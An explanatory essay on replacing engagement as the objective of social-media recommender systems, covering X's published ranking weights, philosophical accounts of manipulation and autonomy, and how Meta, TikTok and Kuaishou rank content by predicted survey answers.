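# Replacing engagement in recommender systems: bridging, user surveys and declared values as ranking objectives

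## How engagement ranking works and why it is called indifferent to reasons

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from far more than anyone could look through. Online shops use one to suggest products, music services use one to suggest songs, and social media platforms use one to fill the feed, the column of posts or videos that a user scrolls through. Early feeds listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Some platforms still offer this chronological feed as an option, but most people don't use it. When Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues surveyed American users of X (formerly Twitter) in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which is the default.

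Every recommender system needs an objective, the quantity its designers build it to maximize. On most platforms the objective consists mainly of predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Researchers and some platforms have tried replacing engagement with users' answers to survey questions, values that users or societies declare, or approval from people who usually disagree with one another. Part of the case for replacing it comes from how engagement ranking behaves, and part from the philosophical charge that a feed built this way manipulates its users.

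### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X's ranking system is unusually well documented because the company published much of its code in March 2023 and again in January 2026. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed the 2023 version step by step. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere on the network. A simple statistical model trims this pool. A neural network then uses several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past behaviour to estimate separately how likely the user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, click through to the author's profile, watch the video or give negative feedback. According to Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, a note for the Integrity Institute, the most important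 predictors of engagement are often how frequently the user has engaged with similar items and how frequently other users have engaged with this one.

The last step turns the list into a single number. The system multiplies each probability p by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

S = Σ (w × p), summed over every kind of engagement.

In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The feed lists posts in order of S. Cunningham believes that almost every platform with personalised recommendations relies mainly on a weighted average of this kind, with hundreds of smaller adjustments such as penalties for likely spam or rules that stop one type of post from filling the screen. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be accurate or inaccurate, while the weights are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth.

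Suppose that three posts reach this last step for one user, with the invented probabilities below, and that only likes, reposts and replies count.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| An explanation of a new rent law | 12% | 6% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| An insult to people who vote as the user does | 1% | 1% | 8% | 1.10 | 0.42 |

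The insult ranks first by a wide margin. The user will probably scroll past it without replying, and almost certainly won't like it, but an 8% chance of a reply alone adds 1.08 points, more than the other two posts' combined score. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other weights stay the same, this narrows the gap but doesn't change the order. The friend's photo would rank first only if the reply weight fell below about 2.4.

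Something close to this seems to have happened on the real platform. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024, asked them about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and collected their feeds with a browser extension. Posts from accounts people chose to follow tended to reflect their values, while the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the mismatch between users' values and the content they engaged with appeared in replies, which seemed to have an outsized influence on what the feed showed next. The study was observational, so it cannot alone establish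 that the weight on replies caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, came close to conceding that it did. Bier said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that X had since boosted the predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, which by Bier's account reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Replies are not necessarily a bad signal. Li and Gao class them as thoughtful engagement because a reply takes more effort than a click. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement on posts linking to credible sources, compared with 33.0% on posts that linked to less credible sources and had the same total engagement. Both findings can be true because people reply for many reasons, but the weighted sum counts a reply the same whether it is a thank-you or a curse.

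### What engagement stands in for

The people who run platforms care most about retention, meaning whether and how often users come back, which they usually track as the number of people active each day. But nobody can directly observe how much one post adds to a person's chance of returning next month. As Cunningham explains, a platform can only infer this from experiments, whereas a like arrives within seconds. Platforms therefore use engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for retention.

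Engagement works fairly well as a proxy for retention. According to Cunningham's summary of experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically raise long-term daily use by between 1% and 9%, and time spent by between 10% and 99%, compared with chronological feeds. In a three-month experiment in 2020, Meta found that a chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Evidence gathered without a platform's help is more mixed. Gauthier and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, users moved to the algorithmic feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to report cutting back on X than those who stayed. Moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on how much they used X.

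When engagement and retention conflict, platforms generally prefer retention and have changed their objectives to match. YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time in 2012; clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe similar changes at Yahoo and Facebook, which began to count how long readers stayed on a page because counting clicks had rewarded catchy titles over good articles. They also warn that optimising for time in the app may well reduce clickbait but could increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

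According to Cunningham, engineers often defend engagement ranking by arguing that engagement reveals what users want and that it is paternalistic for a platform to evaluate quality. Economists call a preference inferred from what a person does a *revealed preference*, and one the person reports when asked a *stated preference*. The argument is serious because people say they want documentaries and then watch something else, and it isn't obvious that a company should favour the stated preference.

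Engagement ranking infers what people want from what they do, and that inference can be wrong. Someone who replies to an insult may not have wanted to see it, let alone want another. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, themselves distinguished content that attracts engagement from content that an ideal feed would put first. Stated preferences also have problems. In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative". People can be mistaken both in what they say about a post and in what they do with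 it, which suggests that neither kind of preference is quite the right standard for ranking.

### The indifference view

Some philosophers use reasons as the standard. They define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of believing, wanting or doing something. If a new law will raise your rent, that is a reason to read a post explaining it. A platform may find it useful to know that a post will probably provoke you into replying, but this fact about you need not be a reason for you to read the post.

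Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has built an account of manipulation on this idea, called the indifference view. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at a particular effect on a person, through means that are "not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target". A manipulator chooses whatever means will work. Wanting to influence someone is not enough to make a person a manipulator. A passenger who warns the driver about an obstacle wants to influence the driver, but chooses the warning because it points to a reason to brake.

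The view competes with a more familiar one, that manipulation is always hidden, which Klenk disputes in *(Online) Manipulation* with cases of manipulation in plain sight. In one, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who dislikes his daughter's planned trip to New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" until she feels guilty enough to cancel. She may understand what he is doing. In another, a moderate Republican knows that radical accounts on Twitter are trying to push her emotional buttons, and believes that the feed favours emotionally charged posts, yet still comes away more resentful of the media and the Left. If Klenk is right about such cases, then publishing the weights does not by itself make X's feed less manipulative, because users who know that a reply counts for 13.5 points are still shown the insult.

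Klenk's earlier paper defined manipulation by what the manipulator intends. The 2024 version replaces intention with function, so the definition can also apply to software, which has no intentions. An influence is non-accidental, and so a candidate for manipulation, if the function of affecting people explains it. For example, a subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, which explains its design whatever any particular designer intended. Klenk's main example is YouTube's "watch next" system. Its influence is non-accidental because it optimises for a specific goal, and it is largely unconstrained in how it reaches that goal. If it offers a viewer an extremist video, it does so because the video serves the goal, regardless of whether the video reveals any reason to watch it.

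On this view, a feed can be manipulative even when its content is good. Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin the case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments, but only because she has calculated that they will win the election. She still manipulates the voters, since she would have dropped the arguments had something else worked better. By the same logic, a feed that puts the explanation of the rent law first because it is predicted to start an argument underneath is just as manipulative as one that puts the insult first, although its user may be better off. Manipulation is also not automatically wrong. Klenk suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer young children who do not yet grasp the reasons for what they are asked to do. Klenk also grants that the view needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves, and that it risks classifying too much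 as manipulation.

In the three-post example, the insult is at the top of the feed only because its 8% predicted chance of a reply, multiplied by the reply weight of 13.5, is large compared with the alternatives. A platform could ban insults, but predicted engagement would still explain the order of the remaining posts. It could lower the weight on replies, as X did, but this would change only a number in the explanation. If the fault lies in what explains the choice of post, it is natural to change the objective, because in a ranking system the objective explains most of that choice.

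### Three replacements and the question they share

One option is to ask users about particular posts, with a question like "was this worth your time?", and to rank posts by the answer a model predicts each user would give. Facebook, for example, has asked people whether they would like to see more posts like the one in front of them. Another option is to let users say in general terms what they value, or let a society decide this collectively, and to favour posts that express those values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for example, a language model labels the values in each post and users set how much each value counts in their own feed. A third option, bridging, rewards content for building understanding or trust across a divide. Designers usually measure this by cross-group approval, meaning approval from people who tend to disagree about other items.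 X uses bridging to decide which notes everyone sees in Community Notes, a programme in which users write and rate short notes on misleading posts.

Bridging, user surveys and declared values all give weight to what people judge or endorse, whereas engagement ranking counts only what they do. These objectives may still reflect users' reasons less than they appear to. Someone can rate a post as worthwhile in a survey because it flattered them. A post can express a value the user holds and still be false or dull. People on both sides of a dispute may approve of a post because it contains nothing either side could object to. In each case the system would still be maximising a recorded number, and creators might write posts to raise that number, as they did with clickbait once they learned that clicks counted. It remains to be settled whether each replacement tracks the reasons users have for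 giving a post their attention or is only another proxy.

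## What an objective must do to count as sensitive to reasons

A ranking formula gives every post a score but has no term for reasons, so whoever builds or audits a feed has to work out whether the score is related to people's reasons for attending to the post. Philosophers disagree about what makes something sensitive to reasons, and their disagreements are useful to a builder because they show several ways an objective can fail to reflect a user's reasons.

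### The item, the signal and the choice of signal

An item can give a user good reasons, as the explanation of the new rent law does for a tenant. A signal can record the user's judgement of those reasons, as a careful answer to "was this worth your time?" does. A platform can choose a signal because it records that judgement. People often confuse these three things, but a feed can have one without the others. If the rent-law post tops a feed only because it starts arguments, the post gives good reasons but the signal doesn't record the user's judgement of them. A platform may also rank by answers to a survey question but have chosen that question because it predicts return visits, as Meta did with one of its questions.

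On Klenk's view, whether the feed is manipulative depends on the platform's choice. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) shows why with the example of a politician who argues well only because argument wins votes. Candidate Green is running for US President solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she can't win on that issue. She asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, argues for these positions persuasively, and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the correct ones, so her voters had good reasons for their choice and acted on them. He still thinks she manipulated them, because she chose those positions strictly for their popularity. A manipulator gives whatever reasons will work, whether or not they justify anything, and sometimes good reasons work best.

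Most of Green's voters oppose the environmental policies she goes on to pursue, so one could object to that whatever her motives. Klenk's 2021 preprint *Interpersonal Manipulation* has a version without this complication. A politician who does not care about the environment finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Suppose she then keeps her promises. A critic may well conclude that there is nothing left to object to, because the voters heard sound arguments, judged them for themselves and got the policy the arguments supported. By the same reasoning, a feed with good items and a signal that records users' judgement would be good enough, whatever the company's aims.

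Klenk would reply that this politician treats voters as automatons "who sometimes happen to 'run on' reasons", and that she would switch to fear if it worked better tomorrow. The critic may not share Klenk's view of respect, but the prediction that she would switch is harder to dismiss. Another of Gorin's cases illustrates the risk. Someone spends two months giving you honest and sensible advice so that you will believe an egregious lie later, but has to leave the country before telling it. The advice did no harm, but only by luck. A platform would be in a similar position if it ranked by survey answers while recruiting users and planned to go back to watch time once they had formed a habit. Its users would have good reason to care why it had chosen the survey.

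### Klenk's comparison and its difficulties

Motives are hard to observe, so Klenk suggests asking what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes the manipulator as someone who would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed any reasons. The example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends push messages called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have chosen these messages if the messages had given users no reason to be mindful? If they would, because the messages keep people using the app, then the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's manuscript has "no" as the incriminating answer, which contradicts the paper's own definition and is probably a slip.)

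*Rethinking Manipulation* similarly suggests comparing the method actually chosen with the method one would choose in order to reveal reasons. Someone who wanted only to show people what they had reason to look at would be unlikely to rank an insult above a friend's holiday photo and an explanation of a law that affects the reader's rent. X's 2023 weights produced that ranking with the invented probabilities in the earlier example. Such a gap between the two methods is good evidence of indifference.

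The absence of a gap proves much less. Candidate Green's speeches might match a sincere candidate's word for word, so comparing them would not show that she is insincere. To find that out, we have to imagine circumstances in which the most effective method differs from the most revealing one, and ask which she would use. A platform will eventually face such circumstances in practice, when an experiment shows that a change to the feed improves users' survey answers but reduces their visits. The company will then have to decide whether to launch the change.

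*Interpersonal Manipulation* turns the test into two conditions and counts an influence as manipulative if it breaks either:

- Had the method not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- The method, if chosen, would reveal reasons to the person.

Green fails the first condition. The second is strict enough that even a sincere explanation would fail it if nobody understood it. That is in tension with Klenk's claim elsewhere that manipulation depends on what the influencer does and intends, not on how the other person responds. Both conditions are still useful to someone building a feed, because a well-meant signal can fail to identify what users have reason to see.

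Klenk admits that the idea of revealing a reason needs specifying. The preprint makes a start by proposing that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act as their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. The method can be a picture or a display of emotion as well as an argument, so a feed of photographs is not automatically worse than a feed of essays. Since a ranking system allocates attention, the reasons that matter most here are reasons for attention. The rent-law post, for example, gives a tenant reasons to check the lease, but the ranking system influences whether the tenant reads the post at all. The reason to read it is that the law will raise the rent, and a headline can either reveal this or withhold it to get the click.

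Klenk concedes that the view may also be too broad. Sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons, so much ordinary commerce would count as manipulative. Klenk replies that manipulative influence is not necessarily wrong. Nor is all commercial influence manipulative. A marketer whose poster sets out the actual benefits of a new medicine can avoid manipulation without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past it.

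This reply may successfully defend the definition, but it doesn't help people who build recommender systems much. Klenk's definition doesn't allow for degrees of manipulation, so a platform that replaced clicks with an excellent survey question purely to raise retention would get the same verdict before and after, although its users might be far better served. A practical test has to detect that improvement, so it must assess the signal separately from the platform's reason for choosing it.

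### Graff's alternative

Joris Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, thinks that manipulation is the wrong concept to start from. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude, and that it is unclear who or what would have one in algorithmic curation. A company can produce an outcome that none of its employees intended or even foresaw, and ascribing intentions to software is highly controversial.

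Klenk avoids this objection by appealing to function instead of intention, but Graff has another that applies. Pepp and colleagues have proposed that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain effect partly explains why it occurs. Graff considers this an improvement but hard to apply, because usually nobody can explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. The same could be said of Klenk's view, which also depends on explanation. The objection is strong against attempts to judge individual recommendations but weaker against attempts to judge objectives, because people choose the objective and often leave a record of why. For example, anyone can see that X multiplied the predicted chance of a reply by 13.5, even if no one knows why the network put that chance at 8% for a particular post.

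Graff proposes the autonomy risk view, which holds that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. Graff compares such influence to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whatever the motive and whether or not a particular person falls ill. On this view, autonomy requires that people can act on considerations that really count in favour of what they are doing, and that these reasons fit their own commitments and plans.

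Graff's view differs from a simple demand for good content in that the content must fit the person's own plans. Graff imagines a user, Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One evening her feed shows her one friend after another at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her own life, and then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. She buys two. She vaguely likes the band, which gives her a reason to go, but that reason has little to do with her plans for her evenings, and much of its pull comes from an insecurity that the feed brought on. One concert hardly matters, but if the feed triggers the same insecurity every evening, Alice may never learn French.

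The view is more lenient than Klenk's toward the politician who argues well and keeps her promises, because her voters' autonomy seems at little risk. It may be harsher on a sincere platform whose feed still gradually undermines people's plans. How often feeds do this is uncertain. Graff offers the examples as illustrations, leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work, and describes findings on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive.

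### Authenticity and considered preferences

Alice acts on a desire she would not endorse. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, builds an account of authenticity around this problem. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Brown distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to keep scrolling, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. In Brown's account, people are authentic to the extent that they act on desires they endorse on reflection and understand what those desires are.

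Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate endorsed desires by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour. If you skip one video and stop on the next for twelve seconds, the system records the same twelve seconds whatever your reason for stopping. You may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may only have caught your eye, and you may have no preference between the two kinds, or think this kind a waste of time and prefer the kind you skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. You may have hated it while you watched, or not watched at all because your spouse was talking to you.

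There is experimental evidence of a large gap between behaviour and endorsement. Brown cites a study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. These people were using their phones more than they wanted to, but a system trained on their use would have treated all of it as wanted.

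Endorsement also has limits as a standard. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contrast accounts of autonomy based on endorsement with accounts that require people to respond to reasons that also make sense from the outside. Endorsement accounts can explain why people feel alienated from their own scrolling, but they deal poorly with manipulation, because someone may wholeheartedly endorse desires that another person implanted. After years of seeing insults in their feed, a user might sincerely report that insults are worth reading.

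The concept of a considered preference is meant to correct for such problems. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the...*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) define it as what a person would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Revealed preferences, by contrast, are choices among the options people happen to notice. Many users who complain about outrage online still engage with it, and the definition suggests three explanations: they may underestimate how much it harms them over time, have nothing better on offer, or give in to an impulse.

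Considered preferences bring an objective closer to reasons, but how close depends on what reasons are, which is an old dispute. As Graff explains, some philosophers hold that you have reason to do whatever you would want to do after deliberating well, so a considered preference more or less settles the question. Others hold that some things are worth doing or avoiding whatever anyone would want, so a considered preference is only good evidence. Designers of a ranking system do not need to resolve this dispute. On either view, nobody can observe what a person would choose under better conditions, so anything a platform records, including a survey answer, is a proxy for that choice.

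People do not always have a settled preference for a system to record. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably never have seen these recommendations if the services had shown her only what she asked for. Brown therefore warns that giving users more control could make it harder for them to discover what they want, and suggests that systems disclose the similarities they infer and ask users whether to act on them. An objective that follows a user's present judgement too closely may miss reasons the user has not yet noticed.

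### The five questions

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any ranking objective:

1. Does the signal record a judgement or only behaviour?
2. Whose judgement is it?
3. Would it change if the user's reasons changed and habits did not?
4. Would the platform keep the measure if it stopped raising retention?
5. Does the link to reasons survive optimization?

The question about judgement comes from Brown's twelve-second pause over a post. Answering a survey is also behaviour, but it differs from pausing in what it expresses. Pressing a button marked "not interested" expresses an assessment of the post, while pausing over it does not.

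If there is a judgement, it may belong to the user, to other people whom a model treats as similar to the user, or to the platform. It also matters whether the user made it after reflection or, like Alice, in a passing mood. The individual user's judgement is not always the right one to look for. For example, people may want public debate to support democracy, but Lazar and colleagues point out that no individual click expresses that commitment.

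A user's reasons can change while their habits stay the same. If the tenant buys a flat, the rent law no longer affects them, but they may still open the app at the same hour and pause at the same kinds of headline. A signal that tracks reasons should then fall for posts about rent. An auditor could simulate such a change by telling some users that a post is out of date or false, and then check whether the signal moves.

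The question about retention applies Klenk's counterfactual to the most likely rival motive. A company can want to make money and still pass, just as the marketer with the honest poster can want to sell medicine. It fails if it would drop the measure as soon as return visits stopped rising. The question is useful even to someone who thinks motives are morally irrelevant, because the answer helps predict how long the measure will last.

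Optimisation is a separate question because a signal can track reasons well until a system starts to maximise it. Graff observes that training a ranking model does not take into account whether the content that raises its metric tracks reasons. Creators and organised users also try to raise scores. Among the posts people see today, a high survey rating may usually mean that a post was useful. Once a system searches millions of posts for high ratings, and creators write for them, a high rating may more often mean the post was flattering.

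The five questions are about whether an objective would select good posts and keep selecting them, not whether a particular post is good, because a large platform ranks far too many posts for anyone to inspect. The answers will usually be matters of degree, and an objective can do well on some questions and badly on others.

### Plain engagement ranking as a model case

Plain engagement ranking maximises only predicted engagement, but real platforms are more complicated. Brown reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that gives a share a weight of 10, a comment 3 and a like 1. It also subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait and 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news. These subtractions add a judgement, but the platform makes it. The five questions have fairly clear answers for plain engagement ranking, which has no such subtractions.

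Engagement signals mostly record behaviour. A like comes closest to a judgement because people often use it to show approval, but they also use it to be polite to a friend. X's 2023 ranking weights counted a like for far less than a reply, which may be thanks or abuse.

It is therefore hard to say whose judgement the score reflects. Even the behaviour it is based on is largely other people's. Brown explains that the core of such a system predicts how you will engage with a post from how users similar to you engaged with similar posts. The tenant may see an insult at the top of the feed because a few thousand strangers with similar histories replied to insults like it.

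When a tenant buys a flat, the engagement score for posts about rent falls only after the new owner has scrolled past enough of them. Engagement is therefore somewhat sensitive to reasons, but it changes late, and only once the person's habits have changed. It can also change when the person's reasons have not. For example, if a spouse starts talking while a video is playing, the user may leave it running, which can raise the predicted watch time for a whole category of videos.

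The record suggests that a platform would drop engagement as a ranking objective if it stopped raising retention. By Klenk's standard, YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time comes close to demonstrating this directly, because the company replaced one measure of engagement with another that served retention better.

Engagement is only weakly linked to people's reasons, and optimising for it weakens the link further. People often have good reason to open a post, such as a friend's photo, but rewarding clicks encouraged clickbait, and rewarding replies encouraged ragebait. Better prediction could make this worse. Graff cites a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, which described working out in real time when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. If such moods predicted clicks, nothing in an engagement objective would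 stop a system from using them, and the more accurately it detected them, the more often it could reach people when their behaviour was a poor guide to what they would endorse.

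## Asking users what they value and ranking by the answers

People's behavior often doesn't show what they thought of a post, and the obvious remedy is to ask them. Milli and colleagues had to ask Twitter users to find out that they did not prefer the political tweets the platform's algorithm selected. An item-level survey is a question about one particular post or video, such as "Is this post worth your time?" No platform can ask about everything it shows, so it has to use a few people's answers to rank everyone else's feeds.

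The fullest public account of this practice is an industry review by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. It came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, five of which said they already predicted survey answers. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary on feed design, *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". It finds that many platforms use surveys only to gauge general sentiment, because they worry that the answers are noisy and that surveys annoy people.

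Both accounts can be right, because the workshop probably attracted companies interested in the subject, and a company can use surveys while giving them little influence. Meta ranks the Facebook feed with over 100 prediction models and describes the ones it uses most. One of these predicts whether the user will find a post worth their time, but Meta places it in the second of three groups, below the main predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time.

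### Wording the question

The wording of a survey question determines what kind of judgement a platform collects. Workshop participants had often seen people answer differently when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. They had also often seen this when people were asked whether they liked a post and whether it was "good for the world". Someone can enjoy a cruel joke and still think the world would be better without it, so whether a feed shows them the joke would depend on which of those judgements it ranks by.

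The answer options also matter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it is hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has responded by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and accepts "uncertain" as an answer. Li, He and colleagues explain in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) that this reduces noise from people who would otherwise have to pick a side.

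Most such questions record users' verdicts but not their reasons. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok survey that asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then gets a list of reasons to choose from, such as that the video is hateful, spammy or uninteresting. This reveals more about users' reasons than a star rating does, but the list follows TikTok's safety guidelines, so people can only give reasons that the company has already thought of.

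A company can also word a survey question so that the answers justify what it wants to do. According to the review, it can experiment until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Users presumably answered sincerely, but Facebook had chosen the question knowing roughly which posts they would rate as bad for the world.

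### Choosing the moment and the people

Kuaishou shows its question at the bottom of the screen once a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that people have seen some of it before they answer. This leaves out the videos that people swipe away at once, which are probably the ones they like least. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) instead surveyed people straight after a video, whether they had watched, liked or skipped it, and showed a playable thumbnail to remind them what it was. Their sample includes unwanted videos, but some of the answers come from people who had hardly seen the video.

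Both companies ask about an experience immediately, before people forget it, but immediate answers are unreflective. Alice, the user in Graff's example who meant to spend her evenings learning French, might have tapped "satisfied" after every clip of her friends at parties and regretted the evening only later. By contrast, the dating app Hinge has a "We Met" feature that asks users how their dates went after they have met in person. A video platform could ask people the next morning which of last night's videos were worth watching, though they might not remember many of them.

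Whom to ask is less controversial. A small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and comments on a platform, and some people use buttons such as "see less" far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore see an advantage in asking about a random sample of video views, because someone who never presses "like" is then as likely to be asked about a video as someone who likes everything.

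Random surveys interrupt people, so platforms use them sparingly. Kuaishou shows a survey question with about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions, which yields at most one answer per 10,000 views.

### Correcting for the people who do not answer

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. TikTok corrects for this with a second model, which estimates how likely each user is to answer. One of its most important inputs is the number of surveys the user has answered before. TikTok weights each answer by one divided by the estimated probability, so an answer from someone who rarely responds also represents many similar people who did not answer.

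Suppose a platform asks 1,000 people whether they liked a video. Half of them are keen on surveys and answer 10% of the time, and the other half answer 1% of the time. The keen half return 50 answers, 40 of them favourable. The reluctant half return five, of which two are favourable. Counting every answer equally, 42 out of 55 people liked the video, or 76%. With the weights, each keen answer counts 10 times and each reluctant answer 100 times:

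(40 × 10 + 2 × 100) / (50 × 10 + 5 × 100) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%.

This figure is right for all 1,000 people if, in each half, the people who answered resemble those who did not. But some people may ignore the survey because they are tired of the app. If nothing in their records distinguishes them from contented users who also ignore it, no weighting can recover their opinions.

Weighting also makes results more sensitive to chance. In the example, five reluctant people carry half the total weight, so a different answer from one of them would have moved the result by ten percentage points. Bakhshi and colleagues, who weighted answers using age, region, activity and time on the platform, trimmed the most extreme cases for a similar reason. Trimming makes an estimate more stable but brings back some of the original bias.

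### Predicting everyone else's answers

Even a well-weighted sample covers a tiny part of what people see, and a ranking system needs a score for every candidate post. The platform therefore trains a model on the answers it has to predict the rest, using the same technology that predicts clicks. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the review, said in an interview that guessing someone's survey answer sounds ridiculous but isn't really any different from guessing whether they will click (Hendrix 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*).

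Survey answers seem hard to predict, though. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, because the same person might rate the same video differently tomorrow. A weak predictor can still improve a feed when it helps to choose among hundreds of candidates, but it is a poor guide to what a particular user thinks of a particular post. Several platforms also found that one model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics, and might need extra survey data to work across all of them.

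In January 2026 Meta described a system of this kind for Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewer "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse, and reduces each to a yes or a no. It then trains what it calls the User True Interest Survey model to estimate the probability of a yes.

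Meta had previously used rules of thumb to identify people's interests. Users said that only 48.3% of the videos these rules classed as matching their interests did match. The new model raised this share, called precision, to 63.2%. It also raised recall, the share of truly matching videos that the system identifies, from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Meta then tested the new feed on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of the platform's integrity rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure. The change in ratings is the most relevant result because it reflects what people said about the new feed. But Meta trained the model to predict answers to this same survey question, so the test mainly confirms that the system got more of the answers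 it was built to get. An improvement on an independent measure, such as a different question asked a month later, would be stronger evidence that people were better off.

The model's inputs also limit what it can predict. Meta built it as a thin layer on top of the main ranking model, and its inputs are that model's existing predictions plus some new features of the user and the video. In effect, the layer learns from survey answers which patterns of predicted engagement correlate with real interest. For example, it might learn that videos a user will probably finish and share tend to match their interests better than videos they will probably finish but not share. It gives two videos with identical inputs the same score, even if the user would find one fascinating and the other tedious. Pinterest's model, by contrast, predicts users' ratings of visual quality from the images themselves,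 according to thenote.app's *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, a summary of a post by the company.

The scarcity of survey answers also causes trouble in training, because if one model learns from both behaviour and surveys, the far more plentiful behaviour data outweighs the answers. Li and colleagues therefore divided Kuaishou's model into two branches. The main branch learns from behaviour such as clicks and watch time, a separate branch learns only from survey answers, and barriers stop the training of one from overwriting the other. A further step compares pairs of videos and nudges the main branch towards ranking the one with the better survey answer higher.

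Kuaishou tested this for seven days in two parts of its service, on about 5% of its traffic. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by roughly half a percent in both.

### Adding the prediction to the ranking score

The simplest way to use a predicted survey answer is to treat it like a predicted click. TikTok multiplies the predicted probability of each answer by a weight and adds the results to its scores for likes, follows and other engagement. Its model predicts mainly negative answers, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that the video is sexual, so their weights would naturally be negative. After Yu and colleagues launched this system, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the rate at which surveyed users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

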